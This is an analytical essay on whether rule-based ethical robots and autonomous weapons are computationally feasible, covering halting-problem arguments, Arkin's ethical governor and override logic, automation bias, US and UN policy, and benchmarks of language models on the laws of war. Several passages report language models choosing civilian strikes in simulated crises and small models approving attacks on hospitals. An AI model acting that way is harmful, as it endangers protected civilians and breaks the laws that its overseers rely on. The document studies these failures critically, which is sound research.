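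He also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are constrained by what is computationally tractable. On this view, a theory meant to guide someone's actions should not require calculations they cannot perform, and philosophers should revise it if it does. The thesis also bears on blame, because one can ask whether an agent that did wrong had the time, memory and knowledge to work out the right answer.

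A utilitarian could reply that a theory may correctly describe what makes actions right even if nobody can calculate what it requires, and that people can use simpler rules to decide what to do. Stenseke allows for this reply by applying the thesis only where a theory is meant to guide action. He also admits that the thesis's implications for human morality are speculative, because they assume that the mind is in some sense a computer.

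He is firmer about machines, concluding that perfect moral ones are impossible and that designers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. This supports Lin and colleagues if "impossible" refers to applying a theory perfectly, but it does not show that a robot cannot apply the ban on attacking hospitals.

### Arguments from the halting problem

If some moral questions are undecidable, no amount of time would be enough to answer them all. Two works argue for this conclusion from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

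Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write a program, C, that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code. C then runs forever if H's output is yes and stops if it is no. If C is given its own code, it does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

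Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) build a moral problem on this result in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. A villain who says she has reformed delivers software to control a railway switch, and a robot guard has the complete source code. The guard must release her and let her install the software if the code is sound, but must keep her in custody if some input would make it send a trolley into a group of workers. The code always determines the right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every case.

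Requiring the villain's software to finish quickly does not help the guard. Englert and colleagues show how to turn any program B into a fast switch controller. The controller runs B for as many steps as its input is long, and sends the trolley towards the workers only if B has stopped by then. It always finishes quickly, but some input makes it dangerous if and only if B would eventually stop. The guard would therefore have to solve the halting problem for B to judge whether the controller is safe.

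Englert and colleagues give the guard unlimited time and remark that a deadline would only make its task harder. That is true if the guard has to be right in every case. But a guard ordered to reject the software unless it can establish within a day that the code is safe will always reach a decision and, if it reasons correctly, never accept dangerous code. It will also reject some harmless code. In the story, this would keep an innocent engineer in custody, but the railway could release her and go on using the old switch.

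Their military example is harder to resolve this way. In it, terrorists tamper with self-driving vehicles so that whole convoys crash, and armed drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect their software. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Neither default is safe, because firing may kill innocent passengers and holding fire may allow a crash that kills many more. A deadline would force a decision without ensuring that it was correct.

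The authorities could do better by keeping vehicles off the road until their manufacturers have shown that the software is safe. Englert and colleagues recommend such a rule for intelligent machines in general. Producers would have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the inspector no longer has to judge arbitrary code unaided.

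Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to a hypothetical drone sent to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. The drone is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields. The drone starts to reconsider, but its computation may never finish, in which case it continues the attack. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and he argues that the halting problem rules it out.

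The civilians are in danger because the drone's default is to attack. If its designers make it abort unless it completes a new check within two seconds, it will spare them even if the computation would never have finished. A timer can enforce this limit, so nobody has to predict how the computation will behave. Designers can also write the checking program so that it always stops, for example by limiting how often each part can repeat. Turing proved that no single method can predict the behaviour of all programs, but designers can still know that this particular one will finish.

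Passamonti could answer that a drone which aborts because its time ran out has not made a moral decision. He holds that an agent is not acting morally if it falls back on an earlier choice because it failed to make a new one. That may be a good reason to deny that the drone is a moral agent, but the designers of a quasi-Kantian system don't claim that it is one. His conclusion also covers only machines that learn their moral principles from data. He leaves rule-based machines for further investigation and suggests that their behaviour may be more predictable.

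### How often the hard cases arise

The proofs of intractability and undecidability would matter less if hard cases were rare. Englert and colleagues concede that their own cases may be rare and artificial, but add that it is surprisingly difficult to define "most" programs when there are infinitely many. Experience with planning software is encouraging. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, but most of the problems researchers use to test planners are NP-complete or easier, and many planners solve them well.

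A problem can also be easy because one part of it is small. In the do-no-harm test, the number of combinations depends on the number of actions in the plan. A robot that plans six actions ahead has to consider only 64 combinations, no matter how many facts it knows about the town.

In other problems, a robot cannot rely on finding even a nearly optimal answer. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into trouble. The babysitters need a schedule that minimizes trouble. In the general version of this problem, finding the best schedule is PSPACE-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be nearly as good. An army with three drones and thirty suspicious buildings faces much the same difficulty. But a duty may not require the best schedule. If the rule is that a drone must pass each building once an hour, a computer can easily check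 whether a proposed schedule complies.

Hard cases may become more common when an enemy can create them. The villain at the railway could write her code to defeat the guard's analysis. Fighters who know that a robot stops its analysis after two seconds could fill a street with decoys to multiply the possibilities it has to consider. If the robot holds fire when time runs out, the decoys protect the fighters without causing it to shoot civilians, but an army would soon stop using a robot that anyone could paralyse so easily.

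### Proofs before deployment

Designers can do much of the difficult reasoning before the robot has to act quickly. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a computer can check one just by confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. A proof with 10,000 lines might take months to find and less than a second to check.

In a logic with "every" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may never end if there is none. This difference helps the method of Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, whose robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible. The robot can safely give up at a deadline, because without a proof it does not act. Undecidability therefore makes the robot miss some permissible actions but does not lead it to perform forbidden ones.

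Designers can reduce the number of missed actions by proving general results in advance. Suppose they prove that an attack breaks none of the mission's rules if the target is a tank, its crew has not surrendered, and there are no civilians or protected buildings within 300 metres. The proof may draw on hundreds of rules and definitions, but in the field the robot only has to establish that the conditions hold for its target. It will still need to search for a proof, or ask a human, when no stored result covers the situation.

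Engineers can also verify the program that makes the choice. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and two colleagues published work on the formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, their approach grades how serious it is to violate each ethical principle and ranks plans by their worst violation. Comparing plans this way takes little computation once someone has assigned the grades. Because the method is so simple, engineers can hope to prove that the robot will never select a plan when another available plan's worst violation is less serious.

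The main practical objection to such proofs has been the labour they require. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should reduce this labour. A manufacturer could also limit it by verifying only the part of the robot that releases its weapons.

A proof about software covers only the property that engineers have stated, so they need to state it precisely. They can do this for some of a robot's rules, such as a requirement that the weapon stay locked while the software lists a protected building near the target. Other rules are harder to state precisely. To prove that a robot never causes "excessive" civilian harm, engineers would first have to define "excessive", and the proof would be only as good as their definition.

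Even a perfect proof about the software does not establish that the software's information is true. If the cemetery were missing from its map, Arkin's governor could permit an attack on the funeral without violating any property the engineers had proved.

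## Asking less of the machine: narrow missions, human input and a human standard

Many defenders of rule-based robots answer the computational load objection by reducing what the machine has to know. They can limit its mission, for example to areas without cemeteries, so that it matters less whether its map marks them. They can also have people supply some of the knowledge, or ask only that the robot do better than soldiers, who make mistakes too.

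### Narrow missions

Lin and colleagues set modest aims at the start of the Navy report, before they call the computational load impossible. They write that engineers need not create a truly ethical robot in the foreseeable future. It may be enough for the robot to obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement, or to act ethically in "the specific situations in which the robot is to be deployed". For example, a robot that guards an ammunition store needs no rules about hospital ships.

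Limiting a robot's job also reduces the computation. If only ten yes-or-no facts can matter to a fixed sentry gun, it can face 1,024 different situations. A panel of officers and lawyers could decide what the gun should do in all of them in about 85 hours, at five minutes each. If the gun can only wait, call a guard, give a warning or fire, there are also only 64 possible sequences of three actions, compared with 125,000 for a mobile robot with 50 actions. The gun would then be "operationally moral" in Lin and colleagues' sense, because people would have made the moral decisions for it.

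A demilitarised zone suits such a gun especially well. Nobody may enter without permission, so the army can presume from location alone that anyone the gun detects is hostile, and the gun doesn't have to infer the person's intentions. There are few bystanders or buildings, so the effects of a shot are fairly easy to predict. The army can also keep a complete map of a small, closed area, which makes it safer for the gun to treat anything not on the map as absent.

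The presumption that anyone who enters the zone is hostile can be false. The strip between North and South Korea has a farming village in its southern half. In 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the strip, got over the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A gun that fired at everyone it detected would have killed him. Civilians also keep their legal protection when they walk into a forbidden area, so the gun would still have to challenge people and recognise surrender.

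Lin and colleagues warn that no code of conduct anticipates every situation, and this holds even in a demilitarised zone. In 2018 North and South Korea sent soldiers into the zone between them to clear mines and build a connecting road. A robot gun programmed to treat everyone from the other side as hostile would have targeted every North Korean in the working party. An army can switch such guns off for a planned project, but it may not have time if a wildfire drives villagers across the line at night.

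A narrow mission therefore makes surprises rarer without making the robot better at handling them. The robot also has to detect when the conditions its designers assumed no longer hold. It can use a clock and a satellite receiver to check whether it is outside its permitted hours or area, but it has no similar instrument for detecting that the people crossing the zone tonight are refugees. It still has to judge whether its information is sufficient, though less often than it would in a town.

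### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Where designers cannot make the mission narrow enough, people can supply some of the missing knowledge. Briggs thought that Arkin's human override might free a robot stuck in its own reasoning. The override belongs to a component that starts work before the robot leaves its base. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call it the responsibility advisor, because its main purpose is to make clear who is answerable if the robot kills unlawfully. The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

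1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and the software checks them against a stand-in for a military network.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The software displays each obligation to use force in plain language, along with news reports of relevant cases, and the operator accepts the obligations one at a time.
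4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, for the operator to accept in the same way.
5. The operator types his or her name to take responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the ethical governor.

The design calls for explanations of why the attack is militarily necessary and how the robot will identify combatants and keep its response proportionate. Operators could also read what ethicists thought of similar past missions. This authorisation meets part of Wallach's demand for knowledge of effects, since people decide beforehand which targets are worth attacking and which harms count. It helps less with judging whether the information is sufficient. An officer who knows the town might notice that the map has no cemetery, but he would mostly be using the screens to check rules rather than maps.

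To test the prototype, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and tried to set up two missions. One was the funeral in the cemetery, and the other came from a video of an American helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb, killing two, and were then told to kill the wounded survivor. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for both. Arkin and colleagues left to later experiments the question of whether operators who read these screens obey the laws of war more often. Operators who have already set up many missions may well click through the screens without reading them.

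During the mission, people can overrule the governor in either direction. One operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Permitting an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off, and the software then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option of permitting forbidden attacks, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

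The emergency stop helps meet all three of Wallach's demands if the operator has knowledge the robot lacks. He may recognise mourners, foresee that a wall will fall on a school, or hear by radio that the map is out of date. If he sees only the robot's video and labels, he can add judgement but no new information.

The published logic for the override is flawed because it combines the operator's decision with the governor's by "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the operator uses it to stop an attack that the governor has permitted. If new data then leads the governor to withdraw permission, the same override turns the refusal into permission to fire. The rule requiring two people ought to prevent this, but separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack would be safer.

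### The guilt mechanism

Arkin's architecture also restricts the robot after it has done unexpected harm. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call this mechanism guilt, though it is only a running total. After each attack, the robot compares the damage to civilians and their property with the damage the governor predicted. If the actual damage is worse, the total rises, and it does not fall again during the mission. Once the total passes the threshold for a class of weapon, the robot can no longer use that class. More destructive weapons have lower thresholds, and when the total reaches its maximum, the robot cannot fire at all.

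Suppose bombs have a threshold of 30 and the machine gun has one of 80. A bomb that should have harmed nobody injures two people, and the total rises to 40. The robot can no longer use its bombs but keeps the gun. If a burst from the gun then wounds several bystanders and adds 50, the total reaches 90 and the robot loses the gun too, so it can only observe.

The mechanism partly makes up for poor knowledge of effects, but it doesn't identify why a prediction was wrong, so the robot can't correct the prediction. If the harm estimate leaves out chlorine gas, the robot will make the same mistake with its next permitted weapon. The mechanism also depends on the robot detecting the harm. People buried under a collapsed house may not appear in its video, in which case the total does not rise. Nor does the mechanism protect the first victims, which is a serious limitation if the first attack destroys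 an apartment building.

### Supervision at machine speed

People can authorise a mission in advance without a deadline, but they have limited time to decide when supervising an attack. Suppose one operator watches 20 drones and each proposes an attack every two minutes. He has six seconds for each proposal, enough to press a stop button but not to read an explanation and consult his superior. Armies can save time by letting an attack go ahead unless someone objects, an arrangement known as "command by negation", but an attack can then go ahead because the operator didn't see the proposal.

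In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. A human controlled the weapon but had little means of correcting the system's mistake.

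Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it on the same events. Many students with the aid also followed wrong advice that the other instruments contradicted. The participants were not trained pilots, so the figures may not apply to military operators, but the Patriot case suggests that training can strengthen the bias as well as weaken it.

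People can also trust machines too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although their own system had recorded it climbing.

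A person can therefore supply general knowledge in advance and sometimes a decisive fact during a slow operation. In a fast operation, the person mostly approves what the machine proposes, and human approval of a decision that took two seconds does little to meet Wallach's demands.

### Human judgement in US policy and the UN talks

American policy leaves open how much a person must contribute. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this phrase was unchanged from the 2012 version and was a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to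 clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete, and several resemble the narrow-mission defence. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match its commander's intentions, and must otherwise stop or request further input from the operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and a similar panel must approve them again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review before the army can use it in a substantially different environment or against different targets. For example, the army could not move a sentry gun approved for a demilitarised zone to a city checkpoint without another review.

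The directive exempts some supervised systems from this review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they target objects such as incoming missiles. Such attacks leave people the least time to intervene, but the robot also has the least need to understand anyone's intentions when it responds to them.

Congress may make the rules more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft in June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, end its attack and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to use these technologies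 as much as possible.

The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, have not produced a binding rule. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. By September 2026 more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

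A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without starting treaty negotiations. The states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed overnight. By two in the morning the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the conference made no commitment to binding rules.

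The laws of war still apply to anyone who uses these weapons. But as of late 2026, neither the Geneva agreement nor the American directive specifies how many seconds an operator must have before an attack, or what he must be able to see besides the machine's assessment.

### Arkin's case for doing better than soldiers

Arkin responds to the remaining errors by pointing out that people make errors too. Lin and colleagues adopt his standard and aim for a machine that performs better than humans on the battlefield, particularly by committing fewer war crimes. They think this "appears to be a low standard to satisfy", given how often soldiers break the law.

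Arkin relies heavily on a survey that a US Army mental health team conducted in Iraq in 2006, with answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. About a tenth said they had mistreated non-combatants, for instance by kicking them or damaging their property when there was no need. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to say so. Other answers concerned attitudes and training:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
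|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

A robot would not act out of anger or a desire to avenge friends. Arkin and colleagues add that it would never need to claim self-defence, a common excuse when soldiers kill civilians, because its designers can make it put civilian lives before its own survival. Lin and colleagues hope that robots would also report crimes they observed and that their presence would deter soldiers from committing any, but worry about the effect on trust within a unit.

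The survey is good evidence that soldiers' conduct could be better. It is weaker evidence about the computational load objection, because most of the answers concern cruelty, loyalty and anger rather than a lack of knowledge or time. A machine that never abuses prisoners may still mistake a farmer for a bomber. The last row of the table is more relevant, since it shows that soldiers also face situations their rules do not settle.

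The survey also measures how many soldiers mistreated civilians, not how often they did so. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have 500 encounters with civilians, and a tenth of the soldiers mistreat someone once. That is 100 cases in 500,000 encounters, or one in 5,000. A robot that behaved correctly in 99.9 per cent of encounters would do wrong in one in 1,000, five times as often as the soldiers.

Arkin's argument is also hard to combine with the narrow-mission defence. Soldiers have the most opportunity to mistreat civilians in towns and at checkpoints, where a robot would need the most knowledge. In a zone with few civilians, the robot needs little knowledge but has little opportunity to treat civilians better than a soldier would.

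### How the critics compare robots with soldiers

Klincewicz's remark that soldiers know when to stop thinking is partly an answer to Arkin. Soldiers can also notice that something is odd about a situation and wait. Arkin's cemetery scenario, for example, re-enacts a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, so people had already made the decision that the governor later reproduced in simulation. The helicopter crew's instruction to kill a wounded man shows that human judgement can also fail. A robot could do better than the people in the helicopter case and still do worse than those who declined to bomb the funeral.

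Machine errors may also be systematic. If a thousand soldiers and a thousand robots each misjudge one person in a hundred, the soldiers' mistakes will vary with their experience and fatigue. The robots run the same software, so if it mistakes a porter's pole for a rifle, every robot in the city may threaten every porter. An enemy who discovers the error can provoke it repeatedly. Soldiers share errors too, especially when they have had the same bad orders or training. Engineers can correct a thousand robots with one update, but only after someone has found the fault, and by then the robots may have repeated it many times.

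Armies have no agreed test for deciding whether a robot or a human soldier does better. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials against enemies who adapt, and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set a soldier's error rate as the standard. Nobody has a reliable figure for that rate, which would depend on whether the soldier was average, well trained or exhausted. Testers would also have to decide how to weigh a civilian the robot shot against a comrade it failed to protect.

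Rare errors take many trials to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot wrongs fewer than one person in 5,000, testers would need about 15,000 realistic encounters without an error. A computer can simulate that many overnight, but the result is of little use if the simulated crowd contains no porters. The Senate committee's draft would create a register of failures and near misses, which would help measure the machines' side of the comparison. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon wants to cut the budget of its main testing office by two-thirds.

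A fair trial would also include soldiers who have some of the robot's advantages. Arkin and colleagues propose that the software should still check the rules when a person fires the weapon directly. If the shot would break a rule, the first pull of the trigger would produce a warning, and only a second pull would fire. The angry soldier would then have a moment to reconsider, and the soldier who recognises a porter could still decide not to shoot. If a soldier with this software made fewer errors than either the robot or the soldier alone, the robot's advantage over an unaided soldier would be a poor reason to let it fire by itself.

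## Giving the machine more knowledge: hybrid systems and language models

Designers can try to give a robot more knowledge instead of reducing what it has to know. They keep the explicit rules that limit what the robot may do, and add a component that has learned from examples how to interpret a scene. This defence is stronger now than when Wallach and the Navy report stated the objection, because language models contain much of the everyday knowledge that earlier machines lacked. The drawback is that the learned component can be wrong.

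### Learned perception and explicit rules

Lin and colleagues call the computational load impossible but still "defend a hybrid architecture" that combines some top-down rules with machine learning, an approach Wallach and Allen also favour. In their view, either method alone fails in situations nobody foresaw. A robot that only follows rules may do something terrible because the rules require it, and one that only learns has nothing to guide it in situations its experience doesn't cover.

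Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid that draws on virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character rather than its individual acts. A neural network would learn the habits of a good soldier from many examples, much as Aristotle thought people become virtuous through practice. Explicit descriptions of the virtues would help engineers evaluate and explain the robot's behaviour, because a network's outputs don't come with reasons. For the foreseeable future, they would settle for a robot with a "virtuous partial character" that obeys the laws of war and enters only situations it can handle, so the hybrid would still need a narrow mission.

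A designer also has to decide how much to leave to the learned part. If the learned part chooses the robot's actions, the explicit rules can only check choices whose reasons nobody can see. Arkin's governor for armed robots is designed to use the learned part only to interpret the scene, so every decision to fire still depends on rules that people wrote and can read. However, its prototype never included a real classifier.

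### Norm networks

A hybrid robot still has to find the rules that apply to its situation. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015, published as a book chapter in 2017), Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil proposed that robots could do this as people seem to, by storing norms in connected groups and letting their surroundings activate the relevant ones. Someone who enters a library, for example, thinks of being quiet and not of the rules for jogging paths.

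Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz later developed the idea with Paul Bello in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019). They asked people what one should do in everyday places such as a boardroom, and report that 95 per cent of the norms people named applied to only one of the places. They represent a norm as a relation between an action and a context, with a number for how strongly the community demands the action, from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). When two norms conflict, the robot can break the weaker one.

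They warn that comparing every possible plan with every norm could cause a "computational explosion". Suppose a robot has 2,000 norms, of which 50 apply in any one context, and can choose among 50 actions at each step. It then has 6.25 million possible four-step plans. Checking them all against every norm takes 12.5 billion comparisons, while checking them against only the 50 norms that apply takes about 310 million. This cuts the work to a fortieth, but adding a fifth step to the plans multiplies the work by 50, which more than cancels the saving.

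Another of their suggestions does more to reduce the load. The duties active in a context can determine the robot's goals, so that it plans only for those goals. A robot in a nursing home might have ten duties at breakfast time. If someone gives it a goal outside those duties, it asks for clarification before planning anything.

All this depends on the robot recognising the context. It could first classify the whole scene and then activate the norms for scenes of that kind. But if it mistook a wedding where guests were firing rifles into the air for a militia gathering, it would activate the wrong norms. Alternatively, each feature of the scene could activate its own norms, so a coffin would activate a rule about mourners wherever the robot saw it. This would have helped at Arkin's simulated funeral if the procession had left the cemetery. But the robot would still have to recognise the coffin,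 and in 2019 Malle and colleagues thought machines could not yet recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as who is doing what in which role. Testing every possible relation would bring back the computational load the network was supposed to remove.

The norms in their study also differ from the most important laws of war. The ban on attacking people who have surrendered applies everywhere and at all times, so a robot should never deactivate it. Norm networks are better suited to rules of engagement, which change with the place and the mission.

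### From a described scene to a verdict

Language models can supply many of the connections that designers of earlier systems had to write by hand. As an invented example, suppose a robot receives this report: "Two men are firing from an upstairs window of the clinic. A nurse is standing at the door." A language model and a logic engine could process it as follows:

1. Before the mission, lawyers and engineers write the rules in a defeasible deontic logic. One rule forbids attacks on medical buildings. A stronger rule lifts this ban if fighters are attacking from the building and have ignored a warning to stop.
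2. The language model turns the report into facts: MedicalBuilding(clinic), AttackingFrom(men, clinic) and Civilian(nurse). Nobody had to program the robot with the fact that a clinic is a medical building.
3. The logic engine compares the facts with the conditions of each rule. The ban applies. The exception does not, because no fact records an ignored warning.
4. The engine concludes that the robot must not attack, and lists the rule and the facts behind its conclusion so that a person can check them.

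If the men at the window later ignore a warning, the ban no longer protects the building. The robot would then have to consider the nurse under the rule on proportionality.

Researchers have built parts of such a system for other purposes. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes a program that answers questions about short stories. Its language model turns "Sam moved to the bathroom" into a logical fact about Sam, and a reasoner applies general rules to draw conclusions from it. When an answer is wrong, another component learns a new piece of common sense from the story and the correct answer. A robot that learned this way in combat would need someone to supply the correct answer, possibly after it had fired.

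*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to translate legal texts into rules. Errors in the translation are less dangerous because lawyers can check the rules and engineers can prove results from them before the robot leaves its base.

One reason not to have the language model do the legal reasoning too is that models can make mistakes even about the basic logic of duty. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on inferences such as the one from "It is obligatory to answer" to "It is permitted to answer". The models showed human-like biases, including content effects, in which the subject of an argument affects whether they accept it. A logic engine treats arguments of the same form alike, whatever their subject.

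A test from Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University also supports keeping the rules explicit. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) gave language models 9,000 short scenes, each containing an ambiguous request. For example, someone who is cooking might ask for "the spatula" when there is a clean one and a dirty one. The right choice depends on a norm, in this case that people should cook with clean tools.

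| Information the model received | GPT-4.1 (the best model) | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | 57.0% | about 44% |
| Description and a list of logical facts | 59.6% | about 44% |
| Description, logical facts and a list of norms | 99.6% | about 71% |

The logical facts made little difference, perhaps because the models still did the reasoning themselves, without a logic engine. Listing the norms helped a great deal, and was practical because the test involved only nine norms and conflicts between norms. A robot with thousands would need some way of selecting them. The scores without the list also make the models look worse than they were, because people often didn't give the expected answer either. When Abrams and colleagues tested the scenes on people, between 31 and 65 per cent of answers, depending on the norm, picked the expected object and nothing else.

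### Testing models on the laws of war

Language models answer questions about the laws of war fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 per cent, and the weakest averaged about 81 per cent. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. Choosing this answer does not require judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some other questions are even further from combat, including one about a general's financial disclosure form.

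Models do less well when they have to work out for themselves which rules matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, turned 136 real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models for a course of action. Three other language models might have made more independent judges, but Li and colleagues used three of the nine to score the answers, with checklists from military lawyers. These are the results for five of the models:

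| Model | Legal constraints it identified | Decisions that complied with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Models that identified more constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise that a constraint applied. A rule engine could help because it checks every active rule, including those the model missed, but it could not help if the model left out the fact that triggers the rule. The small models often approved attacks on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected by law.

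The small models matter because a robot may have to run its software on board, without a link to a data centre. On a gaming laptop, they took about 27 to 31 seconds to decide and almost never met a five-second limit. Compressing them to a quarter of their size reduced the average time to between 17 and 20 seconds, but Llama-3.2-3B's rate of legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A robot that gets its knowledge from a language model therefore still has a computational load, because it has to wait for the model. Better chips and models will shorten the wait, and a model that only had to list facts might finish sooner than one planning an attack.

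Knowing the law also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it throughout a long conflict. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which models commanded countries over many turns. All three models chose some civilian targets, including GPT-4o, which was among the best on the multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average simulated harm to civilians per strike rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them. The models had no governor, so the results are a reason to add one. By contrast, in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) found that most of the eight models they tested refused requests that explicitly violated the laws of war, which makes the requests easier to judge.

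According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* (2026), US forces have already used language models to identify and prioritise targets in the war on Iran, where they struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in about the same period, though this figure doesn't show how many, if any, resulted from a model's mistake. The Defense Department says that AI tools reduced the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. They also object that AI companies' safety tests leave out international law, and they want testers to evaluate the model together with its operators and their pace of work.

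### The ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is for an autonomous weapon. In December 2024 it announced seven contracts under a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV (DARPA, 2024). The programme develops tests rather than weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes it as a 24-month programme and compares its planned rating scale to the levels engineers use to rate how mature a technology is.

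One scale of this kind appeared in May 2026. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded test that is probably part of the ASIMOV programme. The test's developers include Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor, and it uses a simulator from Duality AI, which had announced a partnership with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025). The test breaks five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a computer can observe in a simulation. For each one, it rates the difficulty of the conditions from 0 to 100 and records whether the system succeeded.

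A task's rating is the lowest rating among the factors that make it hard. Suppose a drone has to recognise vehicles from high altitude, in poor light and fog but almost no rain. If the rain rates only 20, the whole task rates 20. This prevents a developer from using a single difficult factor to claim success under difficult conditions. But all four factors affect how hard it is to see a vehicle, not how hard it is to decide whether to attack it, so "ethical difficulty" in this example mostly means difficulty of perception. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a system's score even rises from 30 to 50 after it fails an easy task, because the failed task no longer counts towards the score. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 per cent, so anyone who reads the score alone will be misled.

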